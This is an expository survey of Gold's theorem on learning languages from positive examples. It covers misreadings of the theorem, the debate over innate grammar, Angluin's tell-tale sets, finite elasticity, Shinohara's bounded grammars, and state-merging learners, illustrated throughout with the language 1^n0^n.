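| Context-sensitive | no | yes | yes |
| Primitive recursive | no | yes | yes |
| Recursive | no | no | yes |
| Recursively enumerable | no | no | yes |

With an informant, the learner can go through a list of testers for the class and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong tester misjudges some string, which the informant will eventually label, so the learner rejects every wrong tester before the first right one and then keeps that one. This method fails for the class of all recursive languages because any program that lists testers for all of them also lists programs that never finish on some strings. Gold showed that no other algorithm succeeds either.

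In the last column, the learner sees only positive examples but can identify everything up to the recursively enumerable languages, because Gold assumed that a primitive recursive rule produces the text, computing the string at each position from the position's number. The learner can go through a list of all such rules and guess the first that would have produced exactly the strings seen so far, in the same order.

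Suppose the text is 10, 1100, 111000 and so on, in order of length. A rule that starts the same way but goes on to list every bit-string must produce 01 at some definite position, say the fortieth. When the fortieth string in the text is different, the learner can discard that rule. The order of the text thus lets the learner rule out over-general hypotheses, as negative examples would. The learner identifies the rule that produces the text, and that rule is also a generator for the language.

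The rule isn't a tester, because nobody can tell from it alone whether 01 will turn up later. When Gold required the answer to be a tester, superfinite classes again could not be identified. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this anomaly, and it is hard to imagine a child learning English by finding the formula that determines which sentence comes next.

### Common misreadings

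The theorem became famous in psychology and philosophy, where people often misunderstood it. Johnson collects examples of these misunderstandings from both supporters and opponents of the view that knowledge of language is innate.

Whether a class of languages is learnable in Gold's sense depends on how its languages relate to one another, not on how complex each one is. The proof needs only languages as simple as the B_i, and any single language is learnable, since a learner can always guess it. Some writers have instead attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the languages. Johnson quotes Terrence Deacon, who took Gold to have shown that nobody could discover rules as intricate as those of natural language without explicit correction. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote in 1996 that sentences with relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense.

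The number of candidate languages does not explain why learning from positive examples can fail, though the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that the space of grammars was too large to search without corrections. For each number n, take the language of all bit-strings with exactly n ones. There are infinitely many of these languages, but no two share a string, so a single example identifies the target.

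Another error comes from confusing finite languages with finite-state grammars. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney proposed several alternatives to innate grammatical constraints in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004). Pinker's reply, *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004), objected that MacWhinney had credited Gold with a proof that finite-state grammars can be learned from positive evidence. Gold proved this for finite languages, which have finitely many strings. Finite-state grammars generate all the regular languages, and that class is not identifiable from text.

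Gold's negative result covers every learner, including those with biases, strategies or poor memories. Heinz (2010), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, says that this includes neural networks and Bayesian methods, since they too turn a sequence of experiences into a grammar. Some have supposed instead that the theorem describes one particular, stupid learner. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff described Gold's learner as unbiased, and Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar. Johnson suspects that they were thinking of the procedure that goes through a list of hypotheses, which Gold used only to show that some classes are learnable.

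Johnson also rejects the complaint that Gold's learner hears bare strings, without meaning or social context. The alphabet could include symbols for the situation in which someone utters a sentence, and the proof would still apply. This is right as long as the enriched languages still form the kind of chain the proof needs, but extra information can break that chain. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), by Peng and colleagues, reports that classes throughout Chomsky's hierarchy, from the regular to the recursively enumerable languages, become identifiable when each string comes with a record of the computation by which a machine accepts it.

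Finally, the failure is not due to a lack of time or computing power. Gold's learner has unlimited time for each guess, and Johnson's proof covers even learners that no computer could simulate. These allowances also mean that the positive results guarantee little in practice. Johnson shows that with a fixed deadline, even a class of two languages can be unlearnable. If the candidates are 1^n0^n and {0,1}*, and the learner has to be right after a million examples, the opponent can present 10 a million times and then continue with a text for whichever language the learner did not guess.

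### Children and missing correction

Many people have taken the theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar. Johnson reconstructs their argument in roughly these steps:

1. If nothing constrains which languages children can hypothesise, then children either have negative examples or cannot learn natural languages.
2. Any such constraints must be innate.
3. Children have no negative examples.
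4. Children do learn natural languages.
5. Therefore children have innate constraints on learning languages.

Only step 1 draws on Gold, and Johnson argues that it shifts between two senses of the word "learn". In Gold's sense, a class of languages is learnable if some learner, perhaps one quite unlike a child, eventually finds the exact language from every possible text. By contrast, almost any child in almost any normal home acquires the local language, or something close enough to it, within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that this requires experience of about 4,280,000 sentences.

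If "learn" has Gold's meaning, step 4 has no support, because no child could learn English from a text designed to mislead. If it has the everyday meaning, step 4 is true, but Gold's theorem gives no reason to believe step 1. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. People who build calculators have no trouble with this, because the problem cases do not come up in ordinary use.

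Johnson's objection seems to rule out any direct inference from the theorem to innate grammar. It does not solve the older puzzle of how children give up errors such as "I enjoy to sing", which linguists call the logical problem of language acquisition. Prinz suggested that children notice when sentences they expect fail to turn up. The learner that retreated after 1,000 uninformative examples used this kind of evidence. An opponent who chose the examples could defeat that learner, but parents don't choose their sentences to mislead their children. Johnson accepts that such indirect evidence could solve the logical problem, though it doesn't help against Gold's theorem.

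Whether children lack correction (step 3) is also in dispute. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone "now-contentious". Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, addressed studies that had found parents respond somewhat differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and argued that children learn without negative evidence. Some researchers have studied recasts, in which an adult repeats a child's faulty sentence in correct form. James Morgan and colleagues reported in 1995 that recasts did not help children's grammar and even seemed to hinder it. In reply, Bohannon, Padgett and colleagues, in *Useful evidence on negative evidence*, applied the same statistical method to artificial data in which they knew whether recasts helped, and found that the method could not detect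 whether they did. This undermines the 1995 finding but does not show that recasts help.

Step 2, from constraints to innate constraints, needs its own argument because Gold's model doesn't represent innateness. Cowie (1997), in *The logical problem of language acquisition*, accepted that children need constraints specific to language but denied that this shows the constraints to be innate. People learn from mostly positive examples in almost every area of life, and nobody thinks that each area has its own inborn faculty. Innate constraints also need not be specific to language. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, notes that today's empiricists also credit children with a rich innate endowment, including abilities to recognise patterns and read other people's intentions, but deny that any of it exists only for language.

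Pinker's defence rests on the fact that infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences, not on Gold's theorem. Any learner that generalises correctly, whether a child or a neural network, must therefore favour some of these grammars in advance. Pinker adds that Chomsky never appealed to Gold's theorems, and that Martin Braine, an opponent of innate grammar, first noticed the lack of negative evidence.

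Pinker also has a good reply to the idea that children learn from what they fail to hear. Never hearing "goed" is not enough to explain why children eventually stop saying it, because a child who learns the made-up verb "wug" in an experiment says "wugged" without hesitation, despite never having heard that either. To learn from a form's absence, a child must already know which absences matter, and for that it needs categories such as "verb". Pinker therefore sees MacWhinney's alternatives to innate constraints as proposals about what the constraints are.

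This establishes that children bring something to the task, which Dupre's empiricists accept, but not that what they bring is specific to language. Evidence on that question has to come from what children do, and Dupre describes some that bears on over-generalisation. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that Ted ordered neither. The corresponding Mandarin sentence means only that he did not order both. If children learning English started with the Mandarin meaning, they would never hear anything to contradict it, because whenever Ted ordered neither dish, it is also true that he did not order both. Children learning Mandarin who start with the English meaning can correct it as soon as an adult uses the sentence about someone who ordered only one of the dishes.

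Researchers have found that children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish start with the narrower meaning, although the adults around them use the broader one. The learner that tried 1^n0^n before {0,1}* used the same strategy, and it works in both cases because there are only two candidates and one lies inside the other. In a similar case in Korean, however, children hear few sentences that could show which meaning is right, and they seem to choose one of the two at random.

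## Tell-tale sets: when positive examples are enough

Gold's theorem discouraged research on learning from positive examples. Shinohara (1990) writes in *Inductive Inference of Monotonic Formal Systems from Positive Data* that the subject got little attention for more than ten years. Research picked up again with Angluin's exact condition for identifiability and the interesting classes that meet it.

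### Angluin's condition

No positive example contradicts a guess that is too large. So before a learner guesses a language L, it needs evidence that the target is not one of the smaller languages inside L.

A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any proper subset of L belonging to the class. Once the whole tell-tale set has appeared in the text, the target language cannot be a proper subset of L. L may still be the wrong guess, but it is not an over-generalisation.

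Take the class of three languages from the running example.

| Language | Smaller languages inside it | Tell-tale set |
|---|---|---|
| 1^n0^n | none | {10} |
| 1^n0^m | 1^n0^n | {1} |
| {0,1}* | 1^n0^n and 1^n0^m | {0} |

The string 1 is not in 1^n0^n, and the string 0 is in neither of the smaller languages because it has more zeros than ones. A tell-tale set for one language can also be contained in others; for example, all three languages contain 10.

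Angluin's theorem is that a class of languages is identifiable from text if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale set. This version applies to countable classes and to learners that may follow any rule, computable or not.

To prove that tell-tale sets are sufficient, we list the languages in any order. After each example, the learner guesses the first language on the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. If no language qualifies, it makes no guess.

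Suppose the list begins with {0,1}*, followed by 1^n0^m and then 1^n0^n. On the text 10, 1100, 111000 and so on, the learner skips the first two languages, because neither the string 0 nor the string 1 ever appears, and guesses 1^n0^n. If the text begins 10, 110, 1, the learner guesses 1^n0^n after 10, makes no guess after 110, and guesses 1^n0^m after 1.

In general, suppose the target is language number z on the list. Each earlier language either lacks some string of the target or contains them all. If it lacks one, that string eventually appears and rules the language out. If it contains them all, the target is a proper subset of it, so the target lacks at least one string of the earlier language's tell-tale set. That string never appears, so the learner never guesses that language. Only finitely many languages come before number z, so after some point the learner guesses none of them.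 The target's own tell-tale set is finite, so it eventually appears in full. Once both have happened, the learner always guesses the target.

For the converse, suppose that some learner identifies every language in the class, and let L be one of them. The learner has a locking sequence for L, a finite sequence of strings from L after which it guesses L and no further string from L changes its guess. The strings in this sequence form a tell-tale set for L. If they didn't, the class would include a proper subset of L that contains them all. A text for that smaller language could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would then keep guessing L and never identify the smaller language.

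The first half of the proof relies on a complete text. If the target is 1^n0^m and the string 1 never arrives, the learner above will never guess 1^n0^m. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, studied texts that leave out some of the target's strings, possibly infinitely many. They therefore changed the goal, so that the learner's guess must eventually contain every string in the text and nothing outside the target.

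### The same language in a larger class

Every finite class of languages meets Angluin's condition. For each smaller language in the class that lies inside L, choose one string of L that the smaller language lacks. Together these strings form a tell-tale set for L. The three languages above would therefore still meet the condition if we added the language of balanced parentheses and the language of strings with equally many ones and zeros. The two added languages would have the tell-tale sets {1010} and {01}, respectively, and {0} would still be a tell-tale set for {0,1}*.

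If the class contains all regular languages, however, {0,1}* has no tell-tale set, because any finite set T of bit-strings is itself a regular language that lies strictly inside {0,1}*. The same argument applies to every other infinite language in the class. Among all context-free languages, 1^n0^n has no tell-tale set either. Every finite language is its own tell-tale set. Gold's result about superfinite classes follows directly.

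Removing the finite languages still leaves {0,1}* without a tell-tale set, because for any finite set of bit-strings, one of the languages that leave out a single bit-string contains the whole set.

### What a computable learner needs

The learner in the proof looks up tell-tale sets, but an algorithm may be unable to find them. Lange and colleagues survey the learning of classes where a program can decide, given a language's number on the list and a string, whether the language contains the string. The regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages are all such classes. What a computable learner can achieve depends on how much an algorithm can find out about the tell-tale sets.

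| What an algorithm can do with the tell-tale sets | What a computable learner can achieve |
|---|---|
| List each set and stop when it is complete | Identification without ever over-generalising |
| List each set, without indicating when it is complete | Identification in the limit |
| Nothing, though the sets exist | Only correct guesses from some point on, but perhaps switching forever between grammars of the same language |

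The middle row is Angluin's own theorem for computable learners. The learner works as before, but after t examples it uses only the tell-tale strings that the algorithm has listed in t steps. Suppose {0,1}* comes first and the algorithm needs a hundred steps to list its tell-tale string 0. Until then, the learner guesses {0,1}*, even if the target is 1^n0^n. Once 0 is listed, the learner drops that guess if 0 has not appeared in the text. It does so because it has computed more about the class, although no example has contradicted {0,1}*.

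Conversely, a computable learner that identifies a class yields an algorithm for listing the tell-tale sets. For each language, the algorithm starts with a short sequence of its strings and searches for further strings of the language that would change the learner's guess. Whenever it finds some, it adds them to the sequence. It must eventually stop finding them, because otherwise there would be a text for that language on which the learner never settles on a guess. The algorithm cannot detect when this has happened, so it can list the set but cannot indicate when the list is complete.

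*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) emphasises that when a learner must settle on a single grammar, access to the tell-tale sets matters as well as their existence. Other recent work ignores computability and requires only that the sets exist. Kleinberg and Wei restate Angluin's condition in topological terms. They treat each language as a point, and each neighbourhood of that point consists of all the languages that contain some chosen finite set of the language's strings. A language has a tell-tale set exactly when one of its neighbourhoods contains none of its proper subsets. Topologists already called spaces in which every point has such a neighbourhood T_D spaces.

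### The subset principle and conservative learners

Berwick, Wexler and other linguists and computer scientists proposed a simpler rule against over-generalisation, called the subset principle. Under this rule, the learner always guesses the smallest language in the class that fits the examples. The children who begin with the narrower meaning of "not pasta or sushi" behave in line with this principle.

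The principle can be hard to follow, because there may be no smallest language that fits the examples. In one class, for example, language k consists of the string 10 and all strings of k or more zeros. After the single example 10, every language in the class fits, and each contains the next. The class is still identifiable, because the string of k zeros alone is a tell-tale set for language k, but the learner can't use the principle to make a guess until it sees a string of zeros.

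A conservative learner never abandons a guess that fits all the examples so far. If it succeeds in identifying a class, it never over-generalises on that class, because no example would contradict a guess that was too large and the learner would keep it for good. A learner that can look up complete tell-tale sets can always work conservatively. It guesses a language only after the language's whole tell-tale set has appeared, so the guess is never too large, and every wrong guess is eventually contradicted by an example.

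Computable learners can identify some classes that no conservative computable learner can. Lange and Zeugmann proved this with a class based on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Written in zeros and ones, their class contains, for each k, the language of strings with k ones followed by any number of zeros. If program number k halts after s steps on input k, the class also contains, for each m from 1 to s, the finite language of strings with k ones followed by at most m zeros.

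An ordinary learner can identify this class. It reads k off the first example, guesses the infinite language, and runs program k for one more step with each new example. If the program halts, only finitely many candidates remain, and the learner switches to the smallest one that contains every example so far.

A computable conservative learner for this class could be used to solve the halting problem. Show it k ones followed by no zeros, then by one zero, two zeros and so on. At some point after the second string, it must guess a language that contains all the strings shown and also the next one, or it could not identify the infinite language of k ones followed by any number of zeros. Let m be the number of zeros in the last string shown. If program k halted after m or more steps, the class would include the language of k ones followed by at most m zeros. The learner would have seen all of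 that language and guessed a larger one, and it would never change its guess because no string in the smaller language contradicts it. Program k must therefore halt in fewer than m steps or never, and running it for m steps shows which. No algorithm can decide this for every k, so no computable learner can identify the class conservatively.

For computable learners, never over-generalising is a stricter requirement than Angluin's condition, because some classes can be learned only by temporarily guessing too large a language.

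### Pattern languages and finite thickness

Finding a tell-tale set for each language separately can take a lot of work, so Angluin also looked for properties of a whole class that guarantee every language in it has one. One of these properties is finite thickness, which means that each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class.

Angluin's main example was the pattern languages. A pattern is a string of symbols and variables, such as 1x0 or xx. Its language contains every string that results from replacing the variables with non-empty strings, using the same replacement wherever a variable recurs. The pattern 1x0 gives all bit-strings of at least three symbols that start with 1 and end with 0. The pattern xx gives 00, 11, 0101 and every other string that is some string written twice. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, her 1979 work on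 patterns already contained much of the structure behind tell-tale sets.

Since no variable can stand for the empty string, a pattern is never longer than the strings it generates. The string 10 can therefore come only from patterns with one or two symbols, and exactly five of them generate it: x, xy, 1x, x0 and 10. Every other string also belongs to only finitely many pattern languages.

Finite thickness gives every language L in the class a tell-tale set. The set contains any one string s of L and, for each language in the class that contains s and lies strictly inside L, one string of L that the smaller language lacks. The set is finite because only finitely many languages in the class contain s.

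Lange and colleagues also describe a learner for such classes that does not use tell-tale sets. After n examples, it considers the first n languages on the list, keeps those that contain all the examples, and guesses the set of strings they all share. Only finitely many languages contain the first example, and the learner eventually discards each of these that lacks some string of the target. The remaining languages are the target and others that contain it, so the strings they share are exactly those of the target.

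This learner would fail on a text for 1^n0^n. After 10 and 1100, the patterns x, xy, 1x and x0 remain. All four generate every string that starts with 1 and ends with 0, so no later string of 1^n0^n rules any of them out. The guarantee does not apply because 1^n0^n is not a pattern language: none of the five patterns that generate 10 generates exactly this language. Restricting a class to make it identifiable can therefore exclude the language someone wants to learn.

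The ban on replacing a variable with the empty string matters as well. Angluin studied regular languages built by joining strings together and repeating parts of them. The class has finite thickness and is identifiable if each repeated part must occur at least once, but it is not identifiable if a part may occur zero times and the alphabet has at least two symbols. In that case the class contains {0,1}* and, for each j, the language of all bit-strings with at most j separate runs of zeros. The strings in any finite set have at most some number j of runs, so one of these smaller languages contains the whole set, and {0,1}* therefore has no tell-tale set.

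### Finite elasticity

Wright introduced a more flexible property, finite elasticity, in 1989. A class has infinite elasticity if there is an endless sequence of strings w0, w1, w2, ... and an endless sequence of languages L1, L2, ... in the class such that each L_k contains every string before w_k but not w_k itself. In such a class, a learner that always guesses some language that fits the examples so far could guess L1, find it contradicted by w1, guess L2, find it contradicted by w2, and so on forever. A class has finite elasticity if no such sequences exist.

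Finite elasticity also guarantees that every language L in the class has a tell-tale set. We can build one by starting with a single string of L. If the strings chosen so far are not a tell-tale set, some language in the class contains them all but is a proper subset of L, so we add a string of L that this language lacks. Repeating this forever would produce an infinite sequence of the kind that finite elasticity rules out. The process must therefore stop, and it stops only when the chosen strings form a tell-tale set.

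Every class of finite thickness has finite elasticity, because infinite elasticity would require infinitely many different languages L1, L2, ... that all contain w0. The converse is false. The class of all languages with exactly two strings has finite elasticity, because L3 would have to contain three strings. It does not have finite thickness, because 10 belongs to infinitely many of its languages. Neither property is necessary for identifiability, since the class of all finite languages has infinite elasticity and a learner can still identify it by memorising the strings it sees.

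Wright proved that if a class of languages has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of at most k of its languages, for any fixed k. A learner can thus identify unions of up to ten pattern languages, for example. The result fails without a limit on the number of languages in each union. The class containing {0,1}* and every single-string language has finite elasticity, because each string belongs to only two of its languages. But unions of any number of these languages include {0,1}* and all finite languages, and by Gold's theorem such a class cannot be identified from positive examples.

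### Limiting the number of rules

Shinohara found that, for every fixed n, the class of all languages that have a context-sensitive grammar with at most n rules is identifiable from text. The limit on the number of rules plays the same role here as the limit k does for unions. A grammar counts as context-sensitive here if the right-hand side of a rule is never shorter than the left-hand side, so context-free grammars qualify if they have no erasing rules, such as S → empty.

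This would be unsurprising if the class were finite. Shinohara notes that automata with at most n states accept only finitely many regular languages over a given alphabet, so the class of those languages is obviously identifiable. But even one-rule grammars generate infinitely many languages between them, because S → w generates a different language for each bit-string w.

The proof uses reduced grammars. A grammar is reduced with respect to a finite set of strings if it generates all of them, but removing any one of its rules would leave at least one string that it no longer generates. The grammar S → 10, S → 1S0 is reduced with respect to {10, 1100} but not {10}, because the first rule alone generates 10.

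Only finitely many languages have a grammar with at most n rules that is reduced with respect to a given finite set of strings. Every rule of such a grammar helps to derive some string in the set. Rules never shorten a string, so neither side of a rule can be longer than the longest string in the set. If the set is 10, 1100 and 111000, for example, neither side can have more than six symbols. There are only finitely many ways to write n rules of limited length, apart from the choice of names for the helper symbols. Shinohara (1989), in *Inductive Inference from Positive Data is Powerful*, had proved the corresponding fact for a type of logic program that works directly on strings.

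Shinohara then shows by induction on n that the class has finite elasticity. With no rules there is only one language, the empty one. For the induction step:

1. Suppose that the claim holds for n − 1 rules but fails for n. Then there are strings w0, w1, w2, ... and grammars G1, G2, ..., each with at most n rules, such that G_k generates every string before w_k but not w_k.
2. For each grammar, count how many strings, starting from w0, it takes before the grammar is reduced with respect to them.
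3. Suppose that some fixed number of strings is enough for all the grammars. Then infinitely many different languages have grammars that are reduced with respect to the same finite set, which is impossible.
4. Suppose instead that there is no such number. Then there are grammars with a superfluous rule for longer and longer initial stretches of the strings. For each of them, take the longest stretch that a smaller grammar, with at least one rule removed, can still generate. That smaller grammar misses the next string. The smaller grammars and the strings they miss form endless sequences of the forbidden kind, with at most n − 1 rules, which contradicts the assumption.

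Context-free grammars with at most three rules and no erasing rules cannot generate the empty string, so the universal language here is the set of all non-empty bit-strings. The rules S → 0, S → 1 and S → SS generate it. Within this class, the universal language has a tell-tale set, the six strings 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A grammar needs at least two of its three rules to generate 0 and 1, and the only third rule that adds all four of the longer strings is S → SS. A text for 1^n0^n never contains the string 0, so a learner that waits for tell-tale sets will never guess the universal language from such a text.

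The limit n on the number of rules has to be fixed in advance, because without it the class would include all finite languages and Gold's theorem would apply. A limit that is too low excludes the target, and a high one delays learning. Since n rules can list any n strings, the tell-tale set of an infinite language must contain more than n strings. With a limit of three, the strings 10, 1100 and 111000 are not enough to justify a guess of 1^n0^n, because a three-rule grammar can generate just those strings. No grammar with only two rules can do so.

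The ban on erasing rules is also essential, and the languages with a limited number of runs of zeros show why. Take these five rules:

S → BAB
A → empty
A → 0A
B → empty
B → 1B

The five rules S → BAB, A → 0A, A → ε, B → 1B and B → ε generate all bit-strings with at most one run of zeros. Changing the first rule to S → BABAB allows two runs, S → BABABAB allows three, and so on, always with five rules. The language of all bit-strings, {0,1}*, needs only three rules. The class of languages generated by at most five context-free rules, some of them erasing, therefore contains an infinite sequence of ever larger languages and also their union, {0,1}*. No learner can identify every language in such a class from positive examples alone.

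Shinohara's theorem also does not guarantee efficient learning. Its proof is by contradiction, so it does not show how large the tell-tale sets are, how many examples a learner will need or how long it will have to search.

A similar result holds for Prolog programs. A clause is linear if no atom in its body is longer than its head, whatever terms replace the variables. For example, the clause even(s(s(X))) ← even(X), where s(X) is the number after X, is linear. For every fixed n, a learner can identify from positive examples what a program of at most n linear clauses makes true. This holds even if the examples concern only one of the program's predicates and the learner has no information about the others.

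This result does not cover Patsantzis's programs. In the Chain metarule, P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y), the variable z occurs only in the body and can stand for a string of any length, so the clause is not linear. But if the number of clauses is limited, as it is in Patsantzis's system Poker, the metarules and the three background predicates allow only finitely many different programs. Every finite class has tell-tale sets, though a learner still has to use them.

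### Several guesses at once

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2026) extends Angluin's theorem to learners that may list several guesses at a time.

With one guess, the exact condition is Angluin's. With two guesses, it is that every language L in the class has a finite set T of its strings such that any smaller language in the class that contains T has a tell-tale set of its own. With three guesses, those smaller languages need only meet the condition for two guesses, and so on.

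A learner with one guess cannot learn the class of all languages that leave out at most one bit-string, but a learner with two guesses can. Each language that leaves out exactly one string has a tell-tale set, because none of these languages lies inside another. In general, a learner needs k + 1 guesses for the class of languages that leave out at most k strings.

An opponent can defeat any learner that lists two guesses when the target language is {0,1}* with at most two strings removed. The opponent begins a text for {0,1}* and waits until the learner lists {0,1}*. It then picks a string it has not yet shown, continues with a text for the language without that string, and waits until the learner lists that language. If {0,1}* is no longer on the list, the opponent returns to the text for {0,1}*. Otherwise, it leaves out a second unseen string and waits again. To list this third language,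 the learner must drop one of the other two, and the opponent returns to the text for the one it dropped. The opponent thus completes a text for a language that the learner has dropped infinitely often. If the learner never lists the language that the opponent is waiting for, it fails on that language.

The paper also proves that a learner can identify a class with k guesses at a time exactly when the class splits into k classes, each of which a learner can identify with one. Given such a split, it is easy to build the k-guess learner by running the k one-guess learners side by side and listing all their guesses. For example, two guesses are enough for the finite languages together with 1^n0^n. After seeing 10, 1100 and 111000, the learner lists both the set of those three strings and 1^n0^n, so it never has to choose between them.

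## Over-fitting, and how far to generalise beyond the sample

If a learner may make only one guess, its safest guess is the set of strings it has seen. This memorising learner never over-generalises and identifies every finite language, but it never identifies an infinite one such as 1^n0^n. Its list of examples for 1^n0^n also grows without end, while a grammar for the language needs only two rules, so a preference for short descriptions would count against the list.

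Other learners start from the memorised examples and extend them by a fixed rule. They over-fit if the rule adds too little and over-generalise if it adds too much.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

A prefix of a string is any beginning of it, including the empty string and the whole string. The prefix-tree automaton of a sample is a finite-state machine with one state for each prefix of each example. The strings 10, 1100 and 111000 have ten prefixes: the empty string, 1, 10, 11, 110, 1100, 111, 1110, 11100 and 111000. Reading a symbol takes the machine from one prefix to the prefix one symbol longer. The machine accepts a string if it ends in one of the three states that stand for whole examples, so it accepts only the strings in the sample.

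Merging two states replaces them with one state that keeps the transitions of both. If this gives the machine a choice of moves on the same symbol, the machine accepts a string whenever some sequence of moves on that string ends in an accepting state. Merging never loses a string, because every old path still exists. It can add strings, because a path may now enter through one of the old states and leave through the other.

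| Merged states | States left | Language | Strings of length 20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | {10, 1100, 111000} | 3 |
| 1, 11 and 111 | 8 | One or more ones, then one to three zeros | 54 |
| 1, 11 and 111; separately, all prefixes that contain a 0 | 3 | One or more ones, then one or more zeros | 190 |
| All ten | 1 | {0,1}* | 2,097,151 |

Ten states can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. Every grouping gives an automaton that accepts the whole sample, so positive examples alone cannot rule any of them out. None of these automata accepts exactly 1^n0^n, because no finite-state machine recognises that language. A learner of this kind needs a rule for which states to merge and when to stop.

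### Reversible languages

Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, proposed such a rule. It aims for a zero-reversible automaton, which Erkki Mäkinen defines by three conditions:

1. No state has two different moves on the same symbol.
2. No two states move to the same state on the same symbol.
3. There is at most one accepting state.

The learner builds the prefix tree and merges states only where one of the conditions for zero-reversibility fails. The resulting automaton accepts the smallest zero-reversible language that contains the sample.

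The rule treats two string beginnings as interchangeable as soon as they share one ending. Pilato and Berwick (1985) illustrate this with the sentences "Mary bakes cakes", "John bakes cakes" and "Mary eats pies". "Mary" and "John" share the ending "bakes cakes", so the learner adds "John eats pies".

On the sample 10, 1100 and 111000, the merging goes as follows:

1. The three accepting states 10, 1100 and 111000 become one state, F.
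2. The states 1, 110 and 11100 all move to F on a 0, so they become one state, A.
3. The states 11 and 1110 both move to A on a 0, so they become one state, B.

The start state and state 111, which we can call C, stay as they are. The five states that remain satisfy all three conditions.

| State | On 1 | On 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | – |
| A | B | F |
| B | C | A |
| C | – | B |
| F (accepting) | – | – |

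The string 110100 takes this machine through A, B, A, B, A and F, so the machine accepts it even though it is not in 1^n0^n. The mistake comes from merging 1 and 110, which can both be completed with 0 to give 10 and 1100. Since 1 can also be completed with 100, the rule lets 110 be completed with 100 too. The negative example 110100 would forbid that merge, but this learner has only positive examples.

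The automaton accepts the strings 1w0 in which w consists of balanced parentheses (1 opens, 0 closes) nested at most two deep. There are 512 such strings with at most 20 symbols, and only the three examples belong to 1^n0^n. The automaton therefore over-generalises, yet it also rejects 11110000. When that string arrives, the learner moves to a six-state automaton that allows nesting three deep. In general, after the first m strings of 1^n0^n, the automaton has m + 2 states and allows nesting m − 1 deep. It always rejects the next longer string, so the learner never settles on one automaton. From the second example on, every automaton it guesses also accepts 110100, which is not in 1^n0^n.

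The same rule works well when the target is zero-reversible. Suppose the target is the language of strings with an even number of ones, and the learner has seen the empty string, 0, 11 and 101. The prefix tree has six states. The four accepting states, one for each example, merge. The states 1 and 10 both move to the merged state on a 1, so they merge too. The two remaining states record whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, as the target requires. Later examples never change this guess. No earlier guess can be too large either, because the learner always picks the smallest zero-reversible language that fits the examples, and the target is one of those that fit.

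Angluin also defined a more cautious rule for each number k. In a k-reversible language, two beginnings are interchangeable if they share an ending and their last k symbols are the same. With k = 1, the beginnings 1 and 110 no longer count as interchangeable, because one ends in 1 and the other in 0. On the sample 10, 1100 and 111000, the learner still merges the ten states into seven, but the resulting automaton accepts only the three examples. More examples of 1^n0^n do not help, because only one ending is possible after a string's first 0, and two beginnings made up of different numbers of ones share no ending. The same is true for every larger k, so Angluin's learner only memorises the sample of this language unless k = 0, when it over-generalises.

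English auxiliary verbs combine in a fixed set of sequences, such as "may have been". In *Reversible Automata and Induction of the English Auxiliary System*, the paper with the example about Mary and John, Pilato and Berwick report that a learner of 1-reversible languages acquired the whole system from half of the possible sequences.

Some regular languages are not k-reversible for any k. *On the k-reversibility of finite automata* (Falucskai, 2009) characterises the automata with this property. A simple example is the two-state automaton that accepts exactly the bit-strings containing a 1. For any k, the strings "k zeros" and "1 followed by k zeros" have the same last k symbols, and adding a 1 to either gives a string in the language, but only the second is in the language without the added 1.

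A learner must also fix k in advance. Every finite language is k-reversible once k is at least the length of its longest string, so the class of languages that are reversible for some k contains all the finite languages and some infinite ones. By Gold's theorem, that class cannot be identified in the limit from positive examples alone. To learn it, Angluin used negative examples as well.

### Substitutable languages

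Reversible languages are regular, so this method could not have learned 1^n0^n. Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, applied a similar idea to context-free languages. They formalised the linguist Zellig Harris's proposal from the 1950s that expressions that occur in the same surroundings belong to the same category. Yoshinaka, in *Distributional Learning of Multiple Context-Free Grammars and Related Formalisms*, gives an example. From "A man gave John chocolate", "A man gave a little girl chocolate" and "They like John", the learner concludes that "They like a little girl" is also a sentence.

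The context of a string is what comes before and after it, so in 1100 the first 1 has nothing before it and 100 after it. A language is substitutable if any two non-empty strings that have one context in common have all their contexts in common. A learner sees only some of the contexts in which a string can occur, so it can never check this and has to assume that strings sharing one context share them all.

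Clark and Eyraud's learner collects all the non-empty substrings of its examples and puts two of them in the same group if they share a context. Groups that overlap become one. Each group becomes a symbol of the grammar, and each way of splitting a substring in two becomes a rule. The examples 10 and 1100 produce five groups:

| Group | Substrings | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10, 1100 | S → AB, S → CD |
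| A | 1, 110 | A → 1, A → AS, A → CB |
| B | 0, 100 | B → 0, B → SB, B → AD |
| C | 11 | C → AA |
| D | 00 | D → BB |

The strings 1 and 110 are in the same group because adding a 0 to the end of either one gives an example. They are not interchangeable in 1^n0^n, because replacing the first 1 of 1100 with 110 gives 110100, which is not in the language. The grammar derives this string by using A → AS twice, which splits it into 1, 10, 10 and 0.

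This grammar generates every string 1w0 in which w is balanced. Of the 6,918 such strings with at most 20 symbols, only ten belong to 1^n0^n. Clark and Eyraud's learner rebuilds its grammar only when an example does not fit, and every string of 1^n0^n fits this one, so the learner keeps this wrong grammar permanently. Angluin's learner keeps changing its grammar on this target.

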